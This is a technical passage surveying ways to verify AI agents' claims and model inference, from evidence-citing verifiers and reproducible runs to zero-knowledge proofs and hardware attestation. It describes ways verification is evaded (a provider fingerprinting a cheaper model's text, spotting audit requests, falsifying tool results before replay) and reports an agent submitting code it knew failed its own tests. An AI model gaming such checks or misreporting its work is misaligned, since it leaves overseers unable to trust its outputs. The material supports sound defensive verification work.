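Agents can make their results easier to check by attaching evidence to their claims. Yang and colleagues recommend that coding agents report what their actions established and list the checks they have not yet done. In their example, an agent would report that a component started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client, which does not imply that it works with a real one. Matsakis has agents write an evidence file for each requirement, with their reasoning and the material they relied on. A program confirms that the material is accurate, and the check fails if any of it later changes,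 so the agent has to reconsider. The program can't check the reasoning, but another agent or a person can return to it later.

Sanayei and colleagues build this separation into the verifier. Their system, which judged the savings report discussed earlier, receives a list of criteria for the task. An investigator model searches the files and the log of the agent's actions and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate component retrieves the source. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, a program compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, another model sees only the claim and the cited passage and decides whether the passage fully supports it. The system accepts a verdict on a criterion only if approved claims support it. If the search budget runs out before a criterion is decided, the system marks that criterion as not met.

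The researchers tested this system on 100 jobs that a personal-assistant agent had carried out, such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had judged the work against 2,586 criteria. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the system had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competing verifiers. It cost about $3 per job, 23% less than the strongest competitor overall. Removing the separate check on claims lowered the F1 score by 0.03 and the cost by 40%.

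Nearly all of that benefit came from the model that judged interpretive claims. When Sanayei and colleagues had the same model also handle the exact comparisons, accuracy did not change. This seems to conflict with the dossier experiment, but the model's task was easier because it received one claim and the relevant passage, while the network verifiers had to notice an unspecified problem in a whole dossier. Exact claims were also fairly rare in Sanayei and colleagues' test, so it could have missed a small difference.

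Giving a verifier more evidence doesn't ensure that it will compare the right things. In one set of planted faults, the agent's claims conflicted with the saved files. Two competing verifiers had the full log, and one of them also had access to the files, but both flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones. Sanayei and colleagues' system compared the log with the files, and its detection rate was 90 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate.

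### Building a certificate from claims and tests

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, go further by having models design and run tests. Their system produces a certificate that records each requirement, how the system checked it and what it found:

1. One model rewrites the agent's work as a set of claims before it has seen any test results.
2. Another lists the requirements for success from the original task alone. It doesn't see the agent's account, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal.
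3. A critic looks for cases that would meet the listed requirements but fail the task, or the reverse.
4. Other models propose a way to test each requirement, run the test and review the result.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict. A crash or missing evidence never counts as a pass.

Sun and colleagues tested it on 445 recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench, five at each of 89 jobs that agents carry out by typing commands. The verifier had to choose the best attempt at each job. The choice mattered on only 36 jobs, because all five attempts had succeeded on 50 and all five had failed on three. The verifier chose a successful attempt on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model to score the attempts from their transcripts. Over all 89 jobs, the totals were 80 and 74.

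These figures may overstate the advantage. The scoring method reached about 78 of 89 in its developers' test with a different model. Sun and colleagues also counted a job as correct if any attempt tied for the top rank had succeeded. That rule favours a system that can give several attempts the same verdict over one that gives each a finely graded score.

They then let a working agent use the verifier before it finished. The agent received any counterexamples and could correct its work.

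| Tasks solved | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | 63 of 87 | 73 of 87 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 37 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Each agent attempted each task once, and the verifier made the work take about ten times as long. An agent working alone with that much extra time might also have improved. In this design, checking an attempt can take far longer than producing it. Sun and colleagues estimate that generating one attempt took about three minutes and cost about $0.02, while certifying it took tens of minutes.

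The extra work can find errors that fixed tests miss. One Terminal-Bench job was to write a fast program that calculates a property of a matrix, a grid of numbers. An agent's program passed the official tests, which checked its answers on only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program gave a wrong answer. The agent's own tests had revealed a similar failure, but it submitted the program without fixing it. The certificate includes the matrix, so anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting the model that found it.

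### Where a model's judgment re-enters

Evidence can settle a precise claim, but a model still chooses which claims to test and decides what the task requires. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 criteria on which their system disagreed with the human verdicts. In 48 cases, the system had read the criterion more strictly than people did, often by taking its wording literally. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. The researchers also warn that text written by the agent could mislead the models that check claims.

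Sun and colleagues found similar problems in the six jobs where their system chose badly. On two, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. In one case, the instructions named three software libraries, and the system rejected a working program for also loading a standard component of the programming language. On two others, it could not run the decisive tests. On the last two, it accepted a failed attempt after comparing the agent's answer with data the agent had produced.

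A better model corrects only some of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues repeated selected checks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which did not accept a false answer that the first model had approved. But both models accepted a repaired database after checking it against itself, and both rejected the program with the extra component.

The company could easily make the circular mistake. Suppose the agent saves a table of matched invoices and then writes its list from that table. A verifier that compares the list with the table will find that all 60 pairs agree, including any that the agent matched wrongly. So the company should specify which records count as evidence, such as the bank's statement and the suppliers' original invoices, and prevent the agent from editing them. A model can then read two cleaning invoices and report which month each one covers, quoting the words it relied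 on, and a program can confirm that those words appear on the invoices. If an invoice says only "monthly service" without naming the month, neither the model nor the program can determine whether the supplier billed twice, and someone has to ask the supplier.

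## Running the computation again

A bank statement can show that a listed pair is a real duplicate, but not which model found it. Running the approved model again on the same input can show whether it produces the same list.

*Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes software from Gensyn that issues a receipt for each run, tying the output to the model, prompt and settings. Someone else can check the receipt for tampering, or repeat the job and compare the outputs. They write that a receipt can't show that the prompt was truthful or that the model was right.

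### Why identical runs differ

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The software scores every possible next token and draws one, favouring high scores. A user can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, a number that determines the random sequence, or avoid them by always taking the top-scoring token.

The outputs can still differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models split long sums among many small units. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling.

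These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times on the same input. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though it always picked the top-scoring token.

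### Making runs exactly reproducible

One remedy is to remove every source of variation. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service that does this in four steps:

1. The customer's request fixes the model, the software package, the GPU type, the driver version, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The operator runs the model with code that always adds numbers in the same order.
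3. The operator signs a receipt containing digital fingerprints of the request and the output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both.
4. A checker repeats the run in the same environment and tests whether the two outputs are identical, byte for byte.

In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, every output matched, though that many runs can't rule out a mismatch rate of 0.03%. The special code made responses about 1.8% slower. But when Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the outputs matched, so the checker needs the same type of GPU as the operator. They also found that faulty memory could change the output until they turned on error correction, so an honest operator with a hardware fault could look dishonest.

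Gensyn aims for identical results on different types of GPU. In August 2025 it introduced Judge, a system in which a model rules on questions such as which answer to a reasoning problem is correct. In *Introducing Judge*, Gensyn objects that most model-based judges depend on closed services, whose developers can change the model without notice. Anyone can re-run a ruling made with Judge.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes how Gensyn's code multiplies matrices, the operation that takes up most of a model's computing time. The GPU can work on different cells of the result in any order, but it must add up the terms within each cell in a fixed order, which leaves some of its capacity idle. With this code, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 58% longer to run on a 40 GB A100 and 218% longer on a smaller T4. An 8-billion-parameter model took 98% longer on an 80 GB A100. These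 tests used one GPU and 32-bit numbers. Providers commonly use less precise numbers to save time, so the slowdown would probably be larger compared with an ordinary service.

### Allowing for small differences

The alternative is to let providers use ordinary hardware and accept outputs that differ only by rounding. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this by comparing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token:

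1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones.
2. A program finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores only its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full set of activations in an 8-billion-parameter model.
3. The checker feeds the finished text into the same model and recomputes the activations.
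4. A program accepts the text if the two sets of values are close enough.

Checking is faster than writing because the checker already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel, whereas a model has to write them one at a time. Ong and colleagues say checking is up to 100 times faster, citing earlier work on model serving. Karvonen and colleagues say it is three to five times faster.

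In tests with 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every run by a different model. It also detected three kinds of secretly altered prompt, and runs that used 16-bit numbers when the provider had claimed 32-bit. Smaller savings are harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues expect that TOPLOC can reliably detect 8-bit numbers only if both sides use the same hardware and software.

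A provider can also evade TOPLOC by having a cheaper model write the text and then running the approved model over it once to compute valid fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the approved model could have processed the text, but not that it generated the text.

Karvonen and colleagues close this loophole with Token-DiFR, a method that checks the choice of each token. Many systems sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so only rounding should make their choices differ. Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. When the choices differ, the checker measures how far the total for the provider's token is below the total for its own. If the checker picks "duplicate" and the provider picked "valid", a gap of 0.01 could come from rounding, but a gap of 3 would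 be suspicious.

The evidence builds up over many tokens. After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated honest runs from those of a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting that intermediate results had been stored less precisely typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A list of 60 pairs might therefore be long enough to reveal the compressed model but not the less precise storage. With one Qwen model, the standard score could not reliably detect a change in the randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups.

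Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider, but the provider has to share its seed and sampling method. The same team's Activation-DiFR needs no shared seed and detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. It compresses activations into fingerprints that are 25–75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same detection performance, but it has the same loophole.

### Settling a dispute by recomputing one step

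When two providers run the same job and return different lists, refereed delegation lets a referee find out which is right with much less work than repeating the whole job. Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same 1,024 payments and get different totals. The referee asks both for their running total after payment 512. If the totals match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee then splits that half in the same way, and after ten questions has found a single payment where the bookkeepers agreed on the total before it but not after it. The referee does that one addition to see who made the mistake.

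Arun and colleagues apply this idea to AI models. For a single run of a model, the procedure is:

1. Each provider computes a digital fingerprint for every operation, covering its inputs and its result.
2. The referee finds the first operation where the providers' fingerprints differ.
3. Both providers reveal what they did there. If they used different operations or inputs, the referee checks these against the agreed model and the earlier steps.
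4. If only their results differ, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

One honest provider is enough because the referee calculates the disputed step instead of counting votes. If four of five providers collude on a false list, they win a majority vote 4–1. In refereed delegation, the honest provider can dispute their list, and the referee will rule in that provider's favor however many others disagree. If all five are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong list.

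This reasoning requires honest parties to get exactly the same result at every step. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to ordinary GPUs by setting a tolerance for each operation. The challenger looks for the first part of the model where the two results differ by more than rounding can explain. Across four models, narrowing a dispute to one operation took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the search. For this, the challenger needed 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as one ordinary pass through the model.

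Settling a dispute can still require a vote. Yao and colleagues' system can test the disputed operation against a mathematical limit on rounding error, which requires no vote, but the limit is loose. They attacked this test by making small changes within the limit to alter a model's next token, and succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tighter limits, measured on real GPUs, stopped all 1,250 attempts and caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. But a committee applies those tighter limits, and most of its members have to be honest. EigenAI has a similar weakness, because although one honest checker can detect a false output, a committee rules on the challenge. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the money staked by all verifiers.

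All these challenges have deadlines. In TAO and EigenAI, a result becomes final, even if it is wrong, when nobody challenges it within a set period. In TAO, a party that misses a deadline during a dispute loses. The honest challenger must therefore be online, have enough computing power, and be able to get the data and reply in time. The company should send any refund demands only after the period ends.

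The challenger also needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Outsiders can check openly available models, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can re-run a closed one. The challenger needs the input as well, and the company may not want strangers to see its payment records. EigenAI publishes only encrypted records and decrypts them inside secure hardware during a dispute.

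### Making cheating unprofitable

Nobody needs to re-run every job if random audits and penalties make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a provider receives $R$ for a job that costs $C$ with the approved model and $C'$ with a cheaper one. Cheating then saves $G = C - C'$. If $d$ is the chance that an audit catches a dishonest job and $S$ is the penalty, honesty pays better when

$$R - C > R - C' - dS, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad dS > G$$

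To deter cheating, the chance of detection, $d$, times the penalty must exceed the gain. Suppose the approved model costs the provider $40 per job and a cheaper one costs $10, so cheating saves $30. If the company re-runs 5% of jobs and a re-run detects a substitution 90% of the time, $d$ is 0.045 and the penalty must exceed $667. A provider that cheats on every job will be caught after about 22 jobs on average, by which time it will have saved about $667. A single deposit that the provider loses when caught must therefore exceed $667.

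Some providers can gain more from returning a false result than they would save on computing. A supplier might pay the provider $18,000 to have its double payments removed from the list.

| Share of jobs audited | Penalty needed if cheating gains $30 | Penalty needed if cheating gains $18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,333 | $2,000,000 |
| 5% | $667 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $167 | $100,000 |
| 100% | $33 | $20,000 |

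Yao and colleagues also allow for audits that wrongly penalise honest providers. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$ per job, the condition becomes $(d-\epsilon)S > G$. With a 2% error rate in audits of honest work, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the minimum penalty rises from $667 to $682. Alves and colleagues instead assume that a provider caught cheating loses the gain, which lowers the minimum penalty from $667 to $637.

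The provider must not be able to predict which jobs the company will audit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that customers can already check open models by always asking for the top-scoring token, which requires no shared seed. But a dishonest provider could recognise these requests by their settings and use the approved model only for them.

### The verifier's dilemma

Deterrence can undermine itself if checkers earn money only by finding fraud. Suppose an outside challenger spends $40 to re-run a job, catches 90% of cheating and receives half of a $700 penalty. If a share $p$ of jobs is dishonest, the average check earns

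$$0.9 \times \$350 \times p = \$315p$$

This covers the $40 cost only if more than 12.7% of jobs are dishonest. When cheating is rarer, challengers lose money and stop checking, so providers can cheat safely until fraud becomes common enough to make checking worthwhile again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. A company that does its own audits faces a version of it, because a manager who sees a year of matching re-runs may cut the audit budget.

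TAO's voluntary challengers face this problem because they pay for their own checks and earn a reward only when they prove fraud. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits and use customers' fees to pay the auditors even when the work is honest, so audits can continue when no volunteer has a reason to check.

A paid auditor may still report a match without running anything. The company can check for this by planting altered outputs among the jobs, as it can plant known false pairs among those it gives voters. If the runs are exactly reproducible, it can also hide the provider's output and ask the auditor to submit its own. An auditor that hasn't run the model can't match the hidden output unless it colludes with the provider. Paying auditors for agreeing with one another would reward guessing, as it does with voters.

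### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's run is harder to repeat because the model uses outside information. If the company re-runs its March job in June, the database will contain new refunds, "the last twelve months" will cover different months, and a supplier may have changed its website. An honest agent could then return a different list.

The checker can avoid this by giving the model the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. That also stops the replay from repeating actions, such as sending a refund demand twice. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes software for enforcing companies' rules on AI agents, recommends freezing the code, tool versions, rules, random seeds and date of the source data, and recording the hardware. For the invoice agent, the record would need to include:

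- the model's exact version, its sampling settings and seeds, and the software and GPU type;
- all instructions and tool descriptions, including the date given to the agent;
- every tool call and its full response, in the order the model received them;
- any earlier text that the software shortened or removed to save space.

Which version of the agent to run depends on why an old job is being repeated. *VeriWeave Govern* distinguishes re-execution, which tests the current software on saved inputs, from historical replay, which reconstructs a decision under the rules that applied at the time. Suppose the company told its agent in May to treat "INV-1047" and "1047" as the same invoice number. Running the March data through the current agent shows whether it would now find that pair. Checking whether the provider produced the March list as claimed requires the March version.

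A replay that generates every step afresh can diverge from the record after one small difference. If rounding leads the agent to search for "Acme Ltd" instead of "Acme", the record may contain no response to that search. A tolerant checker can instead test each recorded step separately, by giving the model everything that came before that step and checking whether the step fits.

Testing steps separately also lets the company check only some of them. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, analyse this kind of sampling for parts of a long output. If $f$ of $k$ parts are false and each of $q$ independent checkers tests $r$ parts, the chance that at least one checker tests a false part is

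$$1 - \left[\binom{k-f}{r} \Big/ \binom{k}{r}\right]^q$$

Suppose the agent took 200 steps and the provider used a cheaper model for 40 of them. A checker that tests ten random steps has about a 90% chance of testing at least one of the 40. If the provider altered only one step, the chance of testing it is 5%. In Chong and colleagues' experiment, regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer was about 12 times faster than regenerating all of it. They required exact matches, so their check failed when they used a different type of GPU.

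A replay can match even when the tool results are false. A dishonest operator could delete a payment from the database's response and then run the approved model on the altered version. The replay would match because the model did produce that list from that response. The company can compare the recorded responses with a saved copy of its own database. For information from outside, such as a supplier's website, it would need a record that the operator couldn't have altered. Alves and colleagues plan to extend EigenAI's receipts with signed logs of outside calls.

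## Cryptographic proofs, hardware attestation and signed records

Re-running a model requires its weights, which the leading developers keep secret. A proof of inference lets a provider show which model produced an output without revealing the weights, and the customer doesn't have to repeat the job. Hardware attestation does something similar with much less computation, but the customer has to trust the processor's maker. Signed records show what the agent received from databases and websites.

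### How a proof of inference works

To the customer, the exchange is simple. As *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes it, the provider publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and returns a proof with each answer. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing about the weights. The provider's side of the work has five steps:

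1. It computes the commitment and publishes it. Finding different weights with the same fingerprint would take an impossible amount of computing.
2. It runs the model on the customer's input and records the intermediate values.
3. It expresses the computation as equations that these values must satisfy.
4. It commits to the recorded values as well, so that it can't change them later.
5. It combines all the equations into a single check and issues a short proof that the check succeeds.

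Suppose a toy model scores a pair of payments by multiplying each of two features by a secret weight and adding the results. If the weights are 3 and 2 and the features are 1 and 4, the score is 11. The equations are $u = w_1 \times 1$, $v = w_2 \times 4$ and $s = u + v$. A provider that reports a score of 12 must break at least one equation or use weights that don't match its commitment.

A real model needs far more equations. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) estimates that a single set covering GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have more than a billion. Some operations, such as exponentials, aren't sums or products, so NanoZK looks up their values in a table with 65,536 entries and proves that each value came from the table.

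Checking a billion equations one at a time would defeat the purpose, so proof systems check random combinations of them. In a simplified version, let $e_i$ be the difference between the two sides of equation $i$. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and tests whether

$$e_1 + e_2 r + e_3 r^2 + \dots + e_n r^{n-1} = 0$$

where all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $p$. If every equation holds, the sum is always zero. If even one fails, at most $n-1$ values of $r$ make the sum zero, so the chance of missing the error is below $n/p$. With a billion equations and a prime near $2^{128}$, that is less than one in $10^{29}$.

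The provider must commit to its values before it learns $r$, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. Many systems calculate $r$ from a fingerprint of the commitments, so the provider can produce the whole proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. Random masking prevents the proof from revealing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

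### What the verifier learns

Let $c$ be the commitment to weights $W$, $x$ the input, $y$ the output and $f_W(x)$ the output that the model with those weights gives for $x$. Wang defines the guarantee as a limit on what a dishonest provider can achieve with realistic computing power:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the verifier accepts a proof for } (c, x, y) \text{ although } y \neq f_W(x)\bigr] \le \epsilon$$

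For a model with 32 layers, NanoZK's $\epsilon$ is about $3 \times 10^{-37}$. An accepted proof therefore makes it almost certain that the committed weights produce this output from this input.

A correct proof can accompany a wrong invoice report. If the approved model treats "INV-1047" and "1047" as different invoices, it will leave that pair off the list, and the provider can prove that the approved model produced that list. The proof will be equally valid if the model wrongly counts the cleaning supplier's March and April bills as duplicates. The small value of $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the model's error rate.

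The input can also be wrong, as with a replay. The company would notice missing payments only by comparing the input in the proof with its own records. In some designs, the verifier sees a commitment to the input instead of the input itself, which protects confidential data but makes this comparison harder.

A provider could also run the model many times and submit a proof only for the answer it prefers. If the model samples its words randomly, each seed can produce a different list, and all of them are genuine outputs. The company can prevent this by fixing the seed in advance, but the provider could still try different wordings of the instructions unless the company fixes those too.

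The commitment is also only a number, so someone has to connect it to the model the company approved. The company can do this by asking for proofs while it tests the model. If the later invoice job comes with a proof against the same commitment, the company knows the weights haven't changed since the test.

### FlashProve

Proofs for large models were impractical until recently. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for them. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and other organisations. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's openly available model with 400 billion parameters.

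FlashProve's performance was measured on a single H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores. Most of these figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The two proving times come from 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news article that describes the technical report in more detail.

| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
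|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment, once per model | about 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving one request on its own | about 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | about 223 seconds |
| Size of one proof, for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

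The customer also downloads about 6.5 MB once per model. Checking a proof requires neither a GPU nor the weights.

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. According to 孙, each proof in the main test checked only the first output token. A batch of 24 proofs therefore confirmed 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

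The team also checked every token of a reply. This made no measurable difference to the proving time because the system has to process the full text anyway. The speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only those in the reply.

The researchers calculated the ratio by dividing the GPU time for proving by the time that vLLM, a common program for running language models, needed for "prefill", the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing takes longer than reading, so for a job that is mostly writing, the ordinary run would use more GPU time and proving would probably take a smaller multiple of it.

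### Decoding, number formats and length

FlashProve's main test confirmed that the output token had the highest score of all possible next tokens. This corresponds to greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. If a service picks tokens partly at random, a proof would also have to show that the provider made each draw correctly.

The team tested an integer version of Llama 4, which it had converted from someone else's 4-bit compression of the original weights. The speed comparison used a different version, with 8-bit floating-point numbers. A proof about the integer model doesn't establish what the floating-point model would have written, because the two models round differently. A provider that wants to prove its answers would have to serve the integer version or accept occasional mismatches.

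Each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. If one payment record takes 20 tokens, the company's 40,000 payments take about 800,000, so FlashProve can't currently prove the agent's whole search. But the company could give the model each of the 60 pairs in a separate short prompt, ask for a one-word verdict, and use FlashProve to prove each verdict. At the speed of the 24-request test, proving all 60 would take about nine minutes on one GPU. The proofs would total 1.1 GB, and checking them one after another would take 17 minutes.

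The provider replies at once, and separate hardware later repeats the computation and generates the proof, so customers don't have to wait for it. But if an attacker has tampered with the reply, the customer may act on it before finding out, and a later proof can't undo a leak of information. For the invoices, the company could wait for the proof before sending any refund demands.

A provider could also use less GPU time by proving only a random sample of its answers. Proving every answer takes 72 times the ordinary GPU time, which is impractical for most services, but proving one in 1,000 adds about 7%. As with random re-runs, the provider must not be able to predict the sample, so the customer would have to choose it after receiving the answers.

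### How FlashProve reduces the work

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 17 billion of 400 billion. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called the router selects one of 128 "experts", or blocks of weights, and one shared expert also runs. FlashProve proves only the calculations that took place, and it also proves that the router selected the right expert. It hides which expert was selected, the weights and the intermediate values, but not the model's general design.

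The system also keeps about 232 GB of weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU in sections, so a single GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough. Requests proved in a batch can share part of the check on the commitment, so proving 24 requests takes only about four times as long as proving one.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. 孙 adds that the proof, produced by a system called VerInf, was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a much less powerful machine than a server with an H100, so FlashProve's design accounts for only part of the difference in proving time. FlashProve's proof is also about 5,000 times smaller, which faster hardware can't explain.

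### Whether the FlashProve software is sound

A proof system is only as reliable as the program that checks its proofs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to build FlashProve, and the team considered some of its choices hard to audit. The researchers therefore used the proof language Lean to prove that, under the protocol, honest proofs pass, false ones fail except with negligible probability, and proofs reveal nothing about the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference and a faster one in C++ for daily use. The two gave the same result on every test proof.

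Pogorelec reports that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean the same thing as the paper. The program that generates proofs isn't formally verified. A bug there shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights.

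Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", in a passage Constantin quotes. The company suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets. A provider could also prove that a model had used a million tokens looking for a flaw in a piece of software and found none. A similar proof could show that the invoice agent's model had processed the December payments, which would support that part of the agent's report, but it wouldn't show that the model had compared them carefully.

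Regulators might want to know whether a company uses its chips to run approved models or to train more powerful ones. Proofs of inference can confirm that particular runs took place, but 孙 notes that they can't rule out that the company was also training a model at the same time. To rule that out, a regulator would also need to know the company's total computing capacity and how much of it the proven runs used.

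### DeepProve, NanoZK and zkGPT

Several other systems have published results for GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. Their headline figures are hard to compare because they cover different amounts of work.

*zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) reports proving GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) describes that as a partial implementation for a single token. DeepProve covers every token the model generates. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, or one every 0.34 seconds, and 86 per minute for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

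NanoZK splits the model into layers and proves each one separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output. The verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment, so the provider can't swap the values in between. Because the proofs are separate, many machines can work on them at once. An auditor can also check only selected layers, but the full guarantee requires checking every layer.

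Wang's GPT-2 figures are projections that assume a certain speed-up from GPUs. The largest complete layer Wang tested had a width of 128, meaning that 128 numbers represented each token, whereas GPT-2 uses 768.

| GPT-2 | zkGPT | NanoZK | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 21.8 seconds for one token | about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence (projected) | 0.34 seconds per token, averaged |
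| Total proof size | 101 KB | about 83 KB | not reported |
| Checking time | not reported | about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads (projected) | 1 to 3.7 seconds, for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 |

Wang's own comparison makes NanoZK look better than this because it sets NanoZK's figures for one of the 12 layers, 68 seconds and 6.9 KB, beside zkGPT's 21.8 seconds and 101 KB for the whole model. For all 12 layers, NanoZK's proof is only about a fifth smaller than zkGPT's, and proving would take much longer, about two minutes even with 12 GPUs sharing the work. The systems also ran on different hardware, so even the matching rows don't show which design is more efficient.

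### Checking an open model more cheaply

The proofs take much less computation if the weights are public, because the provider no longer has to hide them. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this case. Most of a language model's computing time goes into multiplying large matrices of weights by lists of numbers. In Maverick, the provider does these multiplications and sends the results to the customer's computer, which checks them and does the lighter calculations itself.

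The check uses the same idea of random combinations. Suppose the provider claims that a matrix $M$ times a list $x$ equals $y$. Comparing a random selection of entries in $Mx$ and $y$ would probably miss a single wrong entry. If $y$ has 8,192 entries and the customer checks 100, the chance of finding the error is 1.2%.

Merbaum and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many entries. If a single wrong entry changes at least 20% of the encoded entries, the probability that 100 random checks all miss it is at most $0.8^{100}$, or about two in ten billion. Encoding the weights takes a lot of work but is needed only once per model, and anyone can verify the result because the weights are public.

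With Llama 4, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU received 24 to 33. Neither machine could have run the model on its own. The provider did almost no extra work, while FlashProve increases the work by a factor of 70 to 95. The method needs a fast connection (1 gigabit per second in the tests) and doesn't work with a closed model. It also requires the company to take part in every run, while anyone can check a FlashProve proof later.

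### Hardware attestation

Attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a processor. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The process then works as follows:

1. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Engineers call this fingerprint a measurement.
2. The software runs in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change.
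3. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

Hardware attestation shows which software started, but not that it wrote a particular answer. To link each answer to the software, the software can create a new signing key inside the protected memory. The processor includes the public half of the key in its attestation, and the software signs every answer with the secret half. The measurement must also cover the model's weights, because otherwise the approved software could load a cheaper model and sign that model's answers.

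Attestation typically slows a large model by a few per cent, because the processor only has to encrypt some data and sign short messages. Merbaum and colleagues also call the performance of attestation systems practical, but warn that their security guarantees may not always hold.

The drawback of hardware attestation is that it requires more trust. The company has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip correctly and keep its signing keys secret, because anyone with those keys could attest to software that never ran. Someone also has to examine the measured software, since a program with a security flaw has just as valid a fingerprint as a safe one.

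In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that extracted secret keys from widely used protected processors and used them to forge attestations. The provider, or the data centre it rents from, has the physical access these attacks require. Attestation therefore protects better against a reseller that swaps models to save money than against an operator willing to open its servers and attach equipment to them.

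Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024, when it launched Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's description at the launch, a user's device checks that particular servers have attested to running software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but can't change or remove them without detection. It also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it and compare its measurements with the log.

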